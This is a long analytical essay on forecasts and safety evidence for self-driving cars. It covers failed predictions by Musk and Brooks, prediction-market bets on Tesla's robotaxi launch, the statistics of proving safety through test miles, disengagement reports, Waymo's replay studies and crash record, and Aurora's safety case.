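Tesla's promises were the most specific. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a million self-driving Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020, but there were none. In October 2024 he said he expected unsupervised driving to start in Texas and California in 2025. Brooks (2025) counted this as the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had said "next year". In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double the fleet, to about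 60.

A promise like this can add a lot to a company's value even if it isn't kept. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an analysis of the bank RBC Capital's target price for Tesla shares. Robotaxis accounted for $181, or 59%, of the target and self-driving software for another $53. Together they made up about three-quarters of it, or $815 billion, though these businesses made almost no money at the time. A more cautious date from Musk would have put some of that value at risk.

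### What experts expected

People who worked on the cars were often much less confident than their companies' announcements. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano recalls that almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought a 50% chance of self-driving taxis in ten cities by July 2023 was too high. Three of them worked on self-driving cars and thought the estimate was crazy. He attributes the story that people were wildly optimistic to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. His acquaintances were not a representative sample, but they were right that the odds were too high.

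Formal surveys of experts have tended to give later dates as time passes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, opened by suggesting that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade. Nearly ten years later, Waymo's fleet has about 4,500 cars.

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders about every two years since 2021. In McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, the consultants called 2023 a tipping point, because some developers were running commercial services while others cut back or left. The next survey, McKinsey's *Where to next?*, found that the expected dates had slipped again. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* gives the changes:

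| Product | Expected in the 2023 survey | Expected in the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2031 | 2032 |
| Fully autonomous private cars | 2030 | 2032 |

Over about two years, the forecast date for robotaxis at scale slipped by one year, and the date for self-driving private cars slipped by about two. If the robotaxi date kept slipping at that rate, robotaxis at scale would arrive in about 2035. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States.

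### Probabilities and bets

Forecasting platforms record an exact question and a probability, which announcements leave out. On Metaculus, many people estimate the chance of an event and the site combines their answers. Forecasters there gave a 35% chance to *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015). *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) had a deadline of the end of 2021. *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (Metaculus, 2022) was about a self-driving taxi ride from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour. The table adds Christiano's original estimate for his bets.

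One way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Event | Forecasts closed | Probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | March 2016 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Taxis in ten American cities by July 2023 | April 2016 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
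| Fully autonomous Tesla demonstration by end of 2021 | October 2021 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Taxi from Oakland to San Francisco by January 2024 | December 2023 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

People could update the two 1% forecasts until shortly before the deadline, when the answer was almost clear, so those forecasts are less impressive than they look. The other two also show less than their scores suggest, because events with a 35% chance fail to happen about two times in three. Christiano thinks a 10% forecast in 2016 would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%, though it would have scored far better. All four answers were "no", so someone who knew nothing about cars and always answered 0% would have scored better than everyone.

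Forecasts of wide use look worse. In Metaculus' *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017), 242 people forecast when half of new cars would be fully autonomous. When the question closed in January 2020, the median forecast was December 2031, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen by December 2027. McKinsey's respondents now don't expect such cars to be viable at all until 2032.

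John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, who writes Coding Horror, that there would be Level 5 cars by January 2030. The bet is still open. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for commercially available Level 5 cars was August 2029, five months before the bet's deadline.

### One launch under two definitions

In January 2025 Musk promised a driverless taxi service in Austin by June, and on 22 June Tesla began carrying passengers there. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*, reports that the service had nearly a dozen cars and carried only invited passengers. An employee rode in the front passenger seat.

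Bettors had staked $7.2 million on a June launch of Tesla's Robotaxi service on Polymarket, where people buy shares that pay a dollar if an event occurs. The terms, given in Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*, allowed a monitor in the car who was not positioned to drive. But they ruled out a service open only to invited users, so the bets on "yes" lost. Electrek found one person who had lost $50,000, and another who had lost $28,000 and then bet $27,000 on a July launch.

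A similar question on another platform, Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), had nearly the opposite rules. Its creator allowed waiting lists and eventually accepted that Tesla had met the requirement for a public launch, but tentatively held that a car is below Level 4 if a monitor must watch the road with a finger on a stop button. Traders put the chance of "yes" at 13%.

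If Tesla had opened the service to everyone in Austin on 30 June but kept its monitors, people who bet "yes" on Polymarket would have won and those who bet "yes" on Manifold would probably still have lost, although the cars would have driven the same way as before.

The launch also shows how a demonstration can lower expectations. Sherwood News reports that bettors gave high odds to Tesla offering unsupervised driving in 2025 until they saw the monitors. The odds were still 59% soon after the launch but later fell much further. According to Brooks, Tesla's paying passengers still rode with monitors at the end of the year.

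In *Automated Driving on Polymarket*, Miller (2026) argues that bettors consistently expect too much of Tesla in the short term because they focus on whether the technology will work and neglect regulators. National Review reports that the journalist Tim Lee, in a bet with Ryan Avent, also took regulation into account, doubting that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s partly because of liability and regulation. Miller's explanation fits California better than Austin, since Texas had light rules and Tesla decided whom to invite and where its monitors sat.

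### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks is the best-documented forecaster in this field. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the premise that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof-of-concept demonstration. Most of his dates are given as "no earlier than" a certain year. Readers called him a pessimist at the time. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

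His record on driverless taxis depends on whether a service counts as driverless if people advise its cars remotely. The table gives scores for three of his predictions under both definitions.

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened | Score if remote advice is allowed | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo in Chandler, October 2020; Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city | Right |
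| The same, but between any two points in at least part of the city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong by eight years | Still open |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities, October 2026 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |

In January 2025 Brooks introduced a mark called "hemming and hawing" for cases like the second row, where an achievement looks like what he said would take much longer but is not what everyone expected. His example was services that seem to run without people but have humans in the loop whom the companies "never disclose". That is too strong for Waymo, which has told California's regulator about its remote assistance and published examples of it. But Brooks could still write in January 2026 that the companies did not advertise how often their cars got help.

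Brooks's critics call this moving the goalposts. In the discussion calvinfo posted as *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another replied that remote advice does not count as a disengagement, so the figure leaves out the help Brooks has in mind.

In January 2019, before the dispute arose, Brooks wrote that a truly driverless service would have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them. By that account, its San Francisco service probably meets Brooks's 2019 definition, which would make his forecast eight years too pessimistic.

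In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed the rule for the third row. He agreed to count services like Waymo's towards the 50 cities, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He declared himself right 18 months early because he did not see how Waymo could go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. To his credit, the change made the prediction easier to prove wrong. But he did not apply it to his prediction for 2032, which would have failed under the relaxed rule. He also underestimated Waymo, which reached 15 cities by the end of October. It would still have to add 35 in the next 14 months to prove him wrong.

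One reader raised a different objection in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), complaining that "no earlier than" dates are too easy. If flying cars came into wide use in 2060, a prediction of "no earlier than 2025" would still be right. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, so it gives Brooks the same advantage as always answering 0%. He has partly allowed for this. In 2022 he marked his prediction of special freeway lanes for driverless cars as too optimistic, even though it was technically correct, because nobody was building them.

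Even so, Brooks's dates were useful in 2018. Executives were promising driverless cars within two or three years, and he correctly predicted that they would take longer. Another reader wanted him to use an independent platform. The Tesla markets show that people would still have argued about definitions, but someone other than Brooks would have settled the arguments.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

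Amara's law, named after the policy analyst Roy Amara, is the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the long-run error to people not noticing how consequences compound. Forecasters of self-driving cars have made both errors, and some switched from overestimating to underestimating after the promised dates of 2020 and 2021 passed.

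Pessimism was greatest after Cruise's crash in October 2023. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said sceptics had been vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. It quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". But California had suspended only Cruise. Waymo kept operating and was giving 150,000 paid rides a week a year after the crash, and AI funding has grown enormously. The column judged the whole technology by one company's failure, much as earlier enthusiasts had judged it by one smooth ride.

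In January 2023 Brooks made another pessimistic forecast, that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). Waymo's parent division still loses about $2 billion a quarter, but it will be years before anyone can tell whether he was right.

Overcorrection is harder to find in numerical forecasts. For example, Christiano's second forecast, which he made in July 2023 after losing his bets, still gave a date that was slightly too early.

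### Self-driving as a guide to AI timelines

People who argue about when AI will do most human work often cite the delay in self-driving. In January 2025, Brooks advised readers to remember the executives' failed predictions about self-driving when they hear that language models will soon take large numbers of jobs, or that humanoid robots will soon learn any manual task. He also denied that coding jobs were about to disappear. Coding agents have since become useful much faster than driverless cars did. This does not refute Brooks, who had allowed that the tasks within jobs might change, but it makes self-driving a poor guide to how quickly that would happen.

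The computer scientist Boaz Barak offered an explanation for such delays in a reply to Christiano's post. In his view, people often correctly predict that a technology will soon overcome what everyone considers the main obstacle, but then discover many smaller problems that they must also solve before anyone can use it. He expected AI to spread as increasingly sophisticated assistants long before it could simply replace a worker. Driver assistance followed this course, reaching millions of cars while driverless taxis were still rare.

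Christiano thinks driving is a special case. Even for people, it depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Drivers make a long sequence of snap judgments they can't review, whereas software engineers can test and check their work before anyone relies on it. He also thinks driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science, because evolution made humans good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly.

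Another reader of his post pointed to computing power. Developers can improve a language model by making it bigger and running it in a data centre, but a car's model has to run on a small onboard chip. The reader roughly estimated that Tesla's chip drew 36 watts, which would use about 0.7% of the battery's energy over ten hours of driving. A chip drawing ten times the power would use about 6.5%, and one drawing a hundred times the power would use 65%. Distillation partly overcomes this limit.

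Christiano has also objected to counting the delay in self-driving cars twice. In a comment on someone else's forecast, Christiano noted that it already assumed AI with human-level learning and then used self-driving cars to argue that further progress would be slow. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that AI will soon learn as well as people do, then halve it to 25% because self-driving took so long. If the delay was mainly because the cars could not learn as people do, the 50% already accounts for it, and the forecaster should not halve the estimate.

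Insiders thought Christiano was too optimistic about self-driving cars, but the researchers he most respected thought his AI forecast was too low. In July 2023, he gave a 30% chance that AI as useful as cheap simulated human experts would exist within ten years. He had spent thousands of hours on AI and only 10 to 20 studying self-driving. These differences are reasonable grounds for trusting his AI forecast more, though he chose which researchers to respect, and people who work on a technology may overrate it, as Musk did. Christiano said the self-driving delay had lowered his expectations for AI, but not below 30%.

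## Whether readiness can be measured before the human is removed

Most forecasters of self-driving cars had only announcements, rides and news reports to go on. The companies' engineers can run a system thousands of times and count its failures. But the safety driver in a test car prevents many of the crashes the engineers want to count, and the engineers have to judge whether the car is ready before it has driven far without a safety driver.

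### What a clean run proves

Suppose a robot succeeds at each attempt with probability R. It will then succeed n times in a row with probability R^n. If that probability is only 5%, a robot this unreliable would rarely produce such a clean record, so engineers say they are 95% confident that the real robot is at least this good. The confidence C is

C = 1 − R^n

Ten perfect runs show with 95% confidence only that a robot's success rate R is at least about 0.74, the solution to R^10 = 0.05. The robot could still fail up to 26% of the time. A robot that fails one run in ten would complete ten perfect runs 35% of the time.

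| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Perfect runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free runs needed to show a given success rate with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so cutting the failure rate tenfold, such as from 1% to 0.1%, takes about ten times as many runs. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

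The formula works only if the test counts every attempt, the attempts resemble the real job and nobody changes the software during the test. Demonstrations usually leave out some attempts. If a robot fails 26% of the time and its makers film 20 sets of ten attempts, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one perfect set. Viewers who see only that set learn much less than the formula suggests.

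### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same formula to cars by treating each mile as an attempt. Its benchmark was the 2013 death rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

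A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to measure its death rate or to show that it was safer than human drivers.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
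| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have that many in 8.8 billion miles, the figure in the second row. If the cars were ten times safer, it would take 88 billion miles. The distance needed grows as the system improves because deaths become rarer.

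The smaller the safety difference between self-driving cars and human drivers, the more miles it takes to show that the cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, detecting a 50% improvement would take roughly 1.1 billion.

Even these figures are optimistic because they are based on a known and fixed human rate. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and many minor crashes go unreported. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would lower the requirement to 64 million miles without a death.

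Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. By 2020, after 11 years of testing, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, or 7% of that distance. In early 2026, its driverless fleet covered 275 million miles about every 16 months. A developer can collect this kind of evidence in a reasonable time only after it has removed the driver from thousands of cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, though they doubted that any method could remove the uncertainty before launch.

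Crashes and injuries are common enough for a test fleet to measure, as the table shows, but the fleet's crash record combines the car's driving with the safety driver's.

### Counting takeovers

California's disengagement reports were the best-known attempt to separate the two. Companies that tested there had to file them for about a decade, and newspapers ranked the companies by the results every year, although the companies objected. Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2019, or one every 13,000 miles. Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge, quoted the company's complaint that the measure "does not provide relevant insights".

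Google's test drivers were told to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for the comfort of the ride, according to Waymo's *Disengage report 2016*. The system also handed over control when engineers wanted to look into minor anomalies. In a study described in DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, more than 80% of disengagements came from drivers who were uncomfortable or cautious. Yet about 75% could be traced to errors in the system's perception, localisation or control, so a precautionary takeover can still point to a real weakness.

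Companies also tested in different places and gave their drivers different instructions. A company that tested downtown and told its drivers to intervene at the first doubt could look 20 times worse than one that tested on quiet freeways and told its drivers to wait. Ranking companies by this number also gave them a reason to have drivers wait longer before intervening, which is dangerous.

Waymo's disengagement rate depends heavily on what counts as a disengagement. For its cars around Phoenix in 2019, Waymo counted every time automated driving stopped, for any reason. It found that 27 of these disengagements, fewer than one in 1,000, would have led to contact with another road user. That implies more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 230 miles. In California, which counted only certain safety-related disengagements, Waymo reported one every 13,000 miles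 in the same year. The roads also differed, but that is unlikely to explain most of the nearly 60-fold gap.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has dropped the reports. The department wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under rules the state adopted on 28 April, companies report system failures, hard braking, collisions and cars that get stuck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A takeover during testing counts only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably.

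The new measure should include far fewer harmless events, but it leaves more to the company's judgment. If a safety driver brakes because the car seems about to misjudge a cyclist, the company must decide whether its software was failing or the driver was being cautious. Outsiders also lose a long-running public data series, which federal researchers were still using in 2024 to classify the causes of disengagements (U.S. DOT, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS*).

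### Replaying what the car would have done

Engineers can learn more from a takeover by working out what would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for takeovers during Waymo's 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained person at the wheel.

For each disengagement, a simulation started from the car's exact position and speed at that moment and ran the version of the driving software that was on the car that day, using the recorded sensor data. It showed what the software would have done next and whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as anything else on the road.

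An overlap in the replay did not always mean the cars would have crashed. Suppose the software was slowing for a pedestrian, and the safety driver, seeing that the pedestrian would not cross, took over and drove on. The car behind never had to brake, so in the replay, where the software keeps slowing, it runs into the Waymo car. Schwall and colleagues handled such cases by replacing the other driver's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react, with realistic response times and braking.

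The cars touched something 20 times in reality, and simulated replays added 27 contacts that the safety drivers had prevented. Two of the real contacts would have been somewhat worse without the safety driver, so the safety drivers prevented 57% of the 47 contacts and prevented or softened 62%. The contacts include touches at less than two miles an hour, and none was likely to cause severe injury. The eight most serious were severe enough to set off an airbag, and five of those happened only in simulation. In all eight, another driver had broken a rule or failed to yield.

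The cars had one real contact every 305,000 miles, or one every 130,000 miles when the replayed contacts are included. The safety drivers therefore made the cars look more than twice as good at avoiding contact as they were.

The replays depend on the model of other people, which gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened, and that some disengagements they judged harmless might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. If only one in 1,000 of the disengagements judged harmless would have led to contact, the number of prevented contacts would double.

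The method also misses mistakes the safety driver didn't notice, because a replay needs a takeover to start from. Schwall and colleagues simulated only the first impact, reasoning that later impacts are rarely worse. That is sensible for collisions between cars, but the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did so after the first impact, when it tried to pull over.

Around the time of the study, Waymo's cars had driven 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel and had one collision, in which another car hit one from behind. At the rate estimated from replays, the expected number over that distance was half a collision. One collision is consistent with that forecast, but also with many others.

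### Simulation and the problem of checking it

A replay lasts only a few seconds and starts from a real situation. Closed-loop simulation can run for much longer and can create situations that no car has encountered. Engineers save each disengagement as a scenario, vary it and test every new version of the software on it. They can also use the variations to estimate a crash rate.

For example, if a certain kind of dangerous cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles, and the simulated car crashes in 1% of 10,000 variations of it, these cut-ins would cause one crash every ten million miles. A test fleet might never have such a crash, but a computer could run all the variations in a day.

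Both numbers in this calculation could be wrong. Engineers have to use road data to estimate how often the cut-in happens, and the 1% depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If real drivers brake a little later than simulated ones and the true figure is 5%, there would be one crash every two million miles. Developers also have to add up the crashes from every kind of dangerous event, including rare ones that nobody has thought to simulate.

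Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road, which works for common events. Schwall and colleagues considered 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor contacts, but too few to draw useful conclusions about severe crashes. To assess the risk of severe crashes, Waymo relies on simulated and closed-course tests of how the car avoids collisions, and on inferences from minor contacts that could have been worse. The evidence about the worst crashes therefore comes largely from the part of the simulator that is hardest to check against real driving.

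Simulation is more reliable when engineers use it to compare two versions of the same software. If the simulated drivers brake slightly too early, both versions probably benefit by a similar amount, so the better one will usually still score better. The same error matters much more when engineers are deciding whether to remove the safety driver, because that decision requires an estimate of the crash rate itself.

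### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so developers combine them in a safety case. Aurora defines this as a structured argument, with claims and supporting evidence, that its vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before car developers did.

The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported directly. Aurora's main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It rests on five others:

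- The truck drives safely in normal operation.
- It stays safe when something breaks.
- The company finds and corrects safety problems.
- The truck copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

The second claim might depend on a narrower claim that the truck can stop if its main brakes fail, and the evidence for that might be track tests of the backup brakes. A clean trip from Dallas to Houston with a test driver aboard would support part of the first claim but provide little evidence for the others. Aurora wrote in its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) that a safety case requires more than a vehicle that drives "well enough for a demo".

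UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires developers to justify their claims and consider a long list of hazards, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. Two companies could therefore both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

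*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's approach. Schwall and colleagues summarise it as several methods used together, because Waymo had found that no single one was sufficient. Waymo combines engineering standards with simulation, closed-course tests and public-road tests, and the 6.1-million-mile study was one input. Its managers then judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. This is reasonable, but an outsider cannot reproduce the decision by applying a published threshold.

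### Aurora's readiness measure

Aurora came closer to setting a public threshold. From 2022 it reported an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", the weighted share of the safety case for its first route that was complete. The company said it would not run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until the whole safety case was complete.

| When | Readiness measure | Points gained per month since the previous figure |
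|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 44% | |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 65% | 7 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 84% | 6 |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | 3 |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | 0.4 |
| February 2025 | 99% | 0.6 |
| April 2025 | 100% | 0.4 |

Aurora had planned to finish the part of the case that covered its driving system by the end of 2023, which it estimated would correspond to about 95%, and it narrowly missed. Its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) gave the end of 2024 as the planned launch date. By October it had moved the launch to April 2025, which it called "modestly later" than intended (*Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024)). It confirmed April in its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and began driverless deliveries on 27 April.

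A slip of four months is a good record in this industry, but an investor who extended the measure's trend would have expected Aurora to finish too early. The measure rose 49 points in less than ten months, and at that speed Aurora would have finished by the spring of 2024. The last seven points took 15 months. This slowdown resembles Karpathy's march of nines, although the measure counts completed claims rather than reliability. In October 2024, the remaining work included some surface streets, the truck's redundant systems and, once again, rarer kinds of roadworks.

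Aurora also measured how often its trucks needed on-site help, which is expensive. On the Dallas to Houston route, 62% of loads needed none in the last quarter of 2023, 80% in the third quarter of 2024, and 95% with the launch software in early 2025, above Aurora's target of 90%. However, a load that received help could still count as needing none if Aurora's own analysis later found the help unnecessary.

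It is also debatable whether the launch was fully driverless. An observer had been riding in the back on some trips. On 16 May 2025, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had requested the change because the truck contained some prototype parts. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that Aurora's analysis showed nobody was needed in the seat.

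In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks that could run without an observer, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing whether to allow this in their own trucks. If launch means having no one in the cab on any trip, Aurora's readiness measure was more than a year too early in reaching 100%.

### Who judges the evidence

The weakness of the readiness measure is that Aurora chose the claims, weights and evidence, and decided when each claim was complete. A score of 100% therefore shows that the company was satisfied. Aurora expected to spend $175–185 million a quarter and had no significant income from driving, so delay was expensive. Waymo's replay study has a milder form of the same problem, because Waymo employees wrote it and used the company's proprietary models of human behaviour.

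Developers can fairly reply that few others could do the work. Urmson said the evidence behind Aurora's case consisted of nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and only the people who built the system know it well enough to find many of its weaknesses. Aurora also postponed its launch in October 2024 when it could have loosened its own criteria, which is some evidence that the process restrained it.

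It also invited two companies that train and assess truck drivers, J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, to evaluate the system as they would a human driver. They found that it met or exceeded the standard for a commercial licence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a driving test samples only a few skills and Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance applies to it.

PACCAR, which knew the truck and had its own reputation at stake, was harder to satisfy and asked for a safeguard that Aurora considered unnecessary. Neither company published the analysis behind its position, so outsiders can't tell which was right. But the disagreement shows that a complete safety case may not persuade even a close partner.

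Regulators could independently judge readiness. For nearly a decade, the federal road safety agency only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments. It did not approve these assessments, which tended to be high-level. California now requires a safety case that addresses at least 14 areas, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). State officials will evaluate its substance and may bring in outside experts.

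The rules still have two limits. The department asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence could be too technical and voluminous to submit. It must also be satisfied that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term. A company that described its evidence selectively might still get a permit. Cruise had permits when its staff failed to give regulators a full account of its 2023 crash, and better rules for assessing evidence would not by themselves have prevented that.

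The Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed, and days later California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test self-driving trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### Removing the human in steps

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and the public sharing the risk, and rules that change as evidence comes in. California's permit process is similar. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

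These distances are far too short to prove safety by counting crashes. A car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that it crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles, roughly 30 times that distance. Even for a truck that drove 500,000 miles without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be about three times the human rate. The mileage requirements can keep out bad systems and expose unforeseen problems, but most of the argument that a system is safe has to come from the safety case.

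Expanding in small steps limits the harm if the argument for readiness is wrong. Waymo drove only 65,000 miles with empty driver's seats around Phoenix in the 21 months before it opened its driverless service there to the public, and Aurora started with one truck, in daylight and clear weather. But small fleets encounter few rare events. Cruise expanded in steps too, and its worst failure came after several million driverless miles.

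### Which method has predicted best

Replaying takeovers has the best record so far, though the evidence comes from one company. Schwall and colleagues estimated a crash rate and the likely types of crash for the area where Waymo was about to open its service, so later driverless operation could test their findings. They found frequent minor contacts, mostly caused by other drivers, and no severe ones. Waymo's driverless cars have since crashed less often than human drivers on comparable roads, which is consistent with these findings. Schwall and colleagues noted that their study could not predict the rate of fatal crashes.

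Disengagement counts ranked the leading companies reasonably well in 2018 but were a poor guide to when a company was ready. Waymo's distance between disengagements in California doubled in 2018 and rose by only about a fifth in 2019, yet the company opened its service in Chandler in 2020.

Aurora's measure predicted the launch date poorly, since the launch came about a year later than the measure's early trend implied. The launch date also doesn't show how safe the trucks are. Even if they had driven all of their 440,000 driverless miles to June 2026 without a crash, that would be too few miles to show that they crash less often than people do.

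## What driverless cars have shown in public service

Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles without safety drivers, enough to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Tesla had driven only about two million driverless miles by the end of September 2026, but its record is a more direct test of whether end-to-end learning gets cars into service sooner.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. About 92 million were around Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with the company's human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable streets.

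| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, luck could have kept the count down. But even if the fleet's true average were nine, about the highest that three crashes plausibly allow, its rate would be roughly 85% below the human rate.

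The figures include every crash, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of the cars' remaining injury crashes. Even perfect driving would not prevent all of them, because another car can still hit a Waymo from behind.

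### How the benchmark works

Waymo calculates its benchmark from police records of crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in each area. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The choice of location matters a great deal, because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

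Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, whereas Waymo must report its own to the federal government. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77 and Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%. The company does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

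The comparison also favours Waymo because many of its cars drive empty, whereas every car with a human driver has at least one person in it who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from all American operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody aboard. Among the more serious driverless crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% overall but in 44% of those with a passenger. Waymo would still have the lower injury rate after two harsh adjustments. Raising its rate by the ratio of 44 to 28 would give about 1.04 per million miles, 72% below the benchmark. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would leave it about 59% below.

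### What independent researchers found

Waymo compiles these figures itself, though it publishes the crash reports behind them. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They kept 736 after removing duplicates, crashes on private property and cases where a person was driving.

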